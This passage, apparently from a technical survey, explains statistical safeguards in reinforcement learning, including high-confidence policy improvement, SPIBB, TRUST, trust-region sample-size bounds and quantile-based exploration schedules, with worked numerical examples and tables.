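where only the 245 and the 6 depend on α. Reducing α to 0.001 raises R_n² by less than 3 per cent. A policy with 50 weights would reach the same radius with about one sixty-fifth of the data. Since the algorithm uses only the product cR_n², tuning c also cancels the effect of both α and the dimension.

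The derivation assumes independent samples and a known Σ. Successive steps of a robot are correlated, so the experiments used every tenth step to estimate F and Σ. These samples are only weakly dependent, but each update has about 100 of them to estimate matrices with roughly 5,000 rows. A moving average over recent updates adds data, though from slightly different policies.

Every update also used 1,000 steps, so R_n stayed almost constant. The experiments therefore support penalising noisy directions, but they did not test how the limit should change with the sample size.

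### Testing a new policy on held-out data

A learner can also propose any policy and adopt it only if separate data show it is better than the current one. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh called this high-confidence policy improvement in 2015. In the version described in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017), the learner trains a new policy on part of the data and mixes it with the baseline in steps of 10 per cent, which gives eleven candidates. It then computes a lower confidence bound on each candidate's performance from the remaining data and returns the candidate with the highest bound.

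The data come from the baseline policy, so the learner has to reweight them to evaluate a new policy. Importance sampling multiplies each recorded return by the probability of the recorded actions under the new policy, divided by their probability under the baseline. The average of the reweighted returns is unbiased but can be very noisy. For example, if the new policy is twice as likely to take each of ten recorded actions, the return is multiplied by 1,024.

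Suppose a website shows item A to 90 per cent of visitors and item B to the rest. Half of those who see A click on it, and 70 per cent of those who see B do, so the overall click rate is 52 per cent. The new policy always shows B. The next table gives the candidate with the highest one-sided 95 per cent bound, assuming that the estimates equal the true values.

| Recorded visits n | Share of visitors shown B | Lower bound on click rate |
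|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10% (baseline) | 36% |
| 100 | 19% | 44% |
| 400 | 46% | 50% |
| 1,600 | 100% | 60% |

The rule moves further from the baseline as data accumulate, although nobody set a limit on the change. Only the last bound is above the baseline's 52 per cent, so with 400 visits or fewer the learner has no proof of improvement. If the learner tests all eleven candidates on the same data, it should divide the permitted risk among them.

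The lower bound usually comes from Student's t-test, which is exact only for normally distributed averages. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) calls an algorithm safe if the probability that it proposes a policy below a chosen performance level is at most δ. It classes the t-test version as "semi-safe" because this guarantee relies on "a false but reasonable assumption". Concentration inequalities give a safe version but need more data. The benchmark in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* includes t-test settings with δ = 0.9 and δ = 1, which mean 10 per cent confidence and none.

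*Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) uses a normal quantile to set the margin for the improvement over the baseline, which is z·σ̂/√n for n held-out observations. When the learned policy abstains from a decision, the method uses the baseline. Across more than 2,000 repetitions on synthetic data, the method's false approval rate was at most 5 per cent.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies a t-test to language models. After fine-tuning, the method uses held-out data to compute an upper bound on a measure of harm. This test can miss rare harms. If one response in 1,000 is harmful and the measure counts harmful responses, a test set of 1,000 responses contains none 37 per cent of the time. The average and σ̂ are then both zero, so the upper bound is zero too. The paper shows that Hoeffding's inequality can replace the t-test.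 This avoids the failure but gives a wider margin.

### Separate limits for each state and action

Data are usually plentiful in some situations and scarce in others, which a single test of the whole policy does not take into account. Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB) counts how often each state-action pair appears in the data. If a pair appears fewer than a set number of times, the new policy must give that action the same probability as the baseline does in that state. The learner may optimise the other probabilities freely.

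Soft-SPIBB replaces this threshold with a budget. In each state, the change in every action's probability, multiplied by an error bound e for that action, must add up to at most ε:

Σ e(s, a)·|π(a|s) − π_b(a|s)| ≤ ε.

Here π is the new policy and π_b is the baseline. The error bound e falls as 1/√N, where N is the number of times the pair appears in the data. If all the counts in a state quadruple, the permitted change doubles.

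For example, let e = 2/√N and ε = 0.1, and suppose the learner moves probability from one action to another. With 25 examples of each action, it may move up to 12.5 percentage points, and with 100 of each, up to 25 points. With 400 examples of one and 25 of the other, it may move up to 20 points, because the action with fewer examples uses most of the budget.

According to *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019), Soft-SPIBB has a looser theoretical guarantee than SPIBB but safely found better policies in experiments. Both guarantees allow a small loss relative to the baseline. Both algorithms also need the baseline's action probabilities, which the learner has to estimate if, for example, the data come from human operators.

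### A trust region from one sample per option

Sample counts are little help when every option has been tried only once. *Is Offline Decision Making Possible with Only Few Samples?* (Zhang, Zhai and Zanette, 2024) shows that a learner can still improve on the baseline by choosing at random among many options. The paper's algorithm, TRUST, works with a fixed set of bandit data in which arm i has N_i samples with noise of standard deviation σ_i.

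TRUST starts from a reference policy, such as choosing all arms equally often, and changes the probability of arm i by x_i. The estimated improvement is the sum of x_i times arm i's average reward. Its standard error is

√(Σ x_i²σ_i²/N_i),

and TRUST's trust region contains every change for which this is at most ε. The radius ε is therefore a limit on the standard error of the improvement. With four times as many samples of each arm, the same ε allows changes twice as large, as long as no probability becomes negative.

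For a change fixed in advance, the margin for error would be at most z_p·ε. But TRUST picks the change that looks best in the data, and this favours arms whose rewards were high by luck. It therefore uses a larger margin G(ε), which the estimated improvement of every change in the region stays within, with probability 1 − δ. This is a quantile of the supremum of a Gaussian process, in other words of the largest error anywhere in the region when the noise is normal. TRUST estimates it by simulating the noise many times and finding the largest error each time. It then tries a range of radii and keeps the one with the highest value of

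estimated improvement − G(ε).

The main test had 10,000 arms with one sample each. Half were good, with rewards spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5. The other half were bad, with normally distributed rewards that had mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. The highest reward almost always comes from a bad arm, because a few of the 5,000 normal draws exceed 1.5. Choosing the arm with the highest lower confidence bound fails too, because all the intervals are equally wide and so this rule picks the same arm.

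Choosing arms at random gives an average reward of 0.5. TRUST's policy achieved 0.92, with a guaranteed value of about 0.6. TRUST cannot determine whether any particular arm is good, but it can shift probability towards thousands of arms with high observed rewards, and the errors largely cancel. The best radius was about 1 per cent of the largest possible radius.

With 1,000 arms whose means rose evenly from 0 to 1, TRUST and the lower-bound method had about the same average reward over eight runs, 0.725 and 0.718. The reward in the worst run was 0.658 for TRUST and 0.239 for the lower-bound method.

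These guarantees concern the average reward of a random choice. A value of 0.92 in the main test means about 8 per cent of choices still go to bad arms. This may be acceptable for advertisements, but not if a bad arm is a dangerous treatment. TRUST also requires known noise levels or upper bounds on them.

### When the step limit sets the sample size

In UA-TRPO, the learner has n samples and derives a limit on its step. In noisy trust-region optimisation the step limit Δ comes first and sets the sample size, because the error in the estimated function values must be at most κΔ². With a normal quantile in place of Chebyshev's inequality, the requirement is

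z_p·σ/√n ≤ κΔ², or n ≥ z_p²σ²/(κ²Δ⁴).

Solving for Δ instead gives

Δ ≥ √(z_pσ/κ) · n^(−1/4).

The shortest step limit that n samples can support is n^(−1/4). With more data, the optimiser can assess shorter steps, whereas in UA-TRPO more data permit longer ones. Using n^(−1/4) as the maximum step in a safety rule would therefore make the rule stricter as evidence accumulated.

Gao, Liu and Luo (2025), in *Trust Region Algorithm for Stochastic Minimax Problems with Decision-Dependent Distributions*, derive the same order for problems in which decisions change the data, as when a price affects demand. For one of the errors in their model, they require n to be at least the larger of

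9q²/(κ²Δ⁴) and 144C²/α².

α is the permitted risk for the whole model, and q is the value that the absolute normal error exceeds with probability α/12. The second expression, which does not depend on Δ, comes from the Berry–Esseen bound on the normal approximation. With α = 0.1 and κ, C and the noise variance all equal to 1, a step limit of 0.1 requires about 626,000 samples. At a limit of 0.5, the first expression is about 1,000, but the second still requires 14,400 samples.

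The proof uses the normal quantile for a single point to bound the largest error in the whole region. That bound generally requires a larger multiplier, such as the quantile of a supremum used in TRUST. The correction would change the constant but not the exponent.

#### Using the same random numbers twice

Dzahini and colleagues' algorithms use the same random draws at both points they compare, a technique called common random numbers. For instance, an optimiser can compare two bus timetables by simulating both with the same passengers arriving at the same times.

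Suppose that for any fixed draw, moving a distance Δ changes the simulated result by at most LΔ. The standard deviation of the difference between the two results is then also at most LΔ, and the requirement becomes

z_p·LΔ/√n ≤ κΔ², or n ≥ z_p²L²/(κ²Δ²).

The table compares the two approaches for z_p = 1.96 and σ = L = κ = 1. The difference has variance 2 when the draws are independent.

| Step limit Δ | Independent draws | Common random numbers |
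|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 300 | 24 |
| 0.2 | 4,800 | 96 |
| 0.1 | 77,000 | 384 |

Ha, Shashaani and Pasupathy (2024), in *Complexity of Zeroth- and First-order Stochastic Trust-Region Algorithms*, show how the gain from common random numbers depends on the simulation. If results can jump when the decision changes slightly, the sample size falls only to order Δ⁻³. If each simulated result is a smooth function of the decision and the simulator also returns gradients, the sample size per iteration needs to grow only logarithmically.

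An optimiser takes about ε⁻² iterations to reach a point where the gradient is at most ε, with Δ shrinking to order ε. With independent draws, it therefore needs about ε⁻²·ε⁻⁴ = ε⁻⁶ simulations in total. Sample sizes of order Δ⁻² reduce this to ε⁻⁴.

In November 2026, Dzahini and colleagues proved the ε⁻⁴ total, up to logarithmic factors, for algorithms that set their sample size as they run. Each iteration draws samples until the largest estimated standard error is at most a multiple of Δ, divided by a slowly growing factor. Because the stopping time depends on the data, the proof uses a time-uniform bound based on Ville's inequality.

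One version of the algorithm draws new samples to check the proposed point. Another reuses the samples it used to choose the point, which needs fewer samples but favours points that looked good by luck. Dzahini and colleagues address this bias with a bound that holds for all points in the trust region at once.

Simulations can use common random numbers, and a machine learning optimiser can evaluate two sets of weights on the same data, but a physical machine cannot repeat the same noise for a second setting.

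### Moving the quantile from pessimistic to optimistic

A quantile can make a learner cautious or exploratory, depending on its sign. *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (Song, Wang and Zhou, 2026) varies the quantile during learning. Its learner keeps a posterior distribution over state-transition probabilities. When planning, the learner estimates the expected value of the next state by the α-quantile of that value's posterior.

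For a fixed policy and a large sample, this shifts the estimated value of the next state by an average of

z_α·σ/√N,

where N is the number of visits to the current state and σ is the standard deviation of the next state's value. With σ = 2, N = 100 and α = 0.1, the shift is −0.26, and after 400 visits it is −0.13. At α = 0.5 there is no shift, and at α = 0.9 the penalty becomes an equally large bonus. Planning many steps ahead adds up these shifts, by a factor of up to 1/(1 − γ).

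The learner recalculates its policy after periods of random length. In period k, it sets the quantile level for each state and action to

α_k = max(1 − δ·r·ln(2k)/√k, α_min).

The ratio r compares the number of visits to this pair with the average over all pairs. The constant δ controls how cautious the schedule is early on, and α_min is the lowest level allowed. The table uses δ = 1 and α_min = 0.2.

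| Period k | Level and z for an average pair | Level and z for a pair with a quarter of the average visits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.20, −0.84 | 0.76, 0.72 |
| 100 | 0.47, −0.08 | 0.87, 1.12 |
| 1,000 | 0.76, 0.71 | 0.94, 1.55 |
| 10,000 | 0.90, 1.29 | 0.98, 1.96 |

The learner starts out pessimistic about average pairs and gradually becomes optimistic. For a rarely visited pair, it is already optimistic in period 10. A safe learner would instead be most careful where it has the least data.

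Song and colleagues prove that regret over T steps, relative to the best policy for the true environment, is at most of order √T, ignoring logarithmic factors. A bound of the same order holds relative to the best policy at the pessimistic level α_min. Both bounds apply to regret averaged over environments drawn from the learner's prior, so they don't guarantee low regret in every environment.

The bound for the true environment includes a term proportional to δ times the number of state–action pairs, which results from early caution. Setting δ to one over the square root of that number gives the usual dependence on the number of pairs. But with 12 pairs, δ is then 0.29, and the level for an average pair never falls below 0.70, so such pairs have no pessimistic phase.

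The researchers compared the adaptive schedule with fixed quantile levels and with posterior sampling, which draws one plausible model and acts as if it were true. They tested the methods on RiverSwim, a chain of states with a small reward at one end and a large one at the other. With six states, the learner with a fixed level of 0.1 stayed near the small reward. With ten states, the learners with fixed levels of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 all stayed there. The adaptive schedule reached the large reward more often than posterior sampling and had lower regret.

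The second environment was a grid with a shortcut that led into a hole 70 or 90 per cent of the time. The adaptive schedule again had lower regret than posterior sampling. Among the fixed levels, 0.3 generally did better than 0.5, but 0.1, though more cautious, was sometimes worse than 0.3.

Song and colleagues distinguish their aim from safe exploration. They want to limit losses from acting on unreliable estimates, a risk that fades as data accumulate, whereas safe exploration deals with outcomes that are undesirable in themselves. Their grid reflects this, because a learner that falls into a hole loses only time and escapes after five steps on average.
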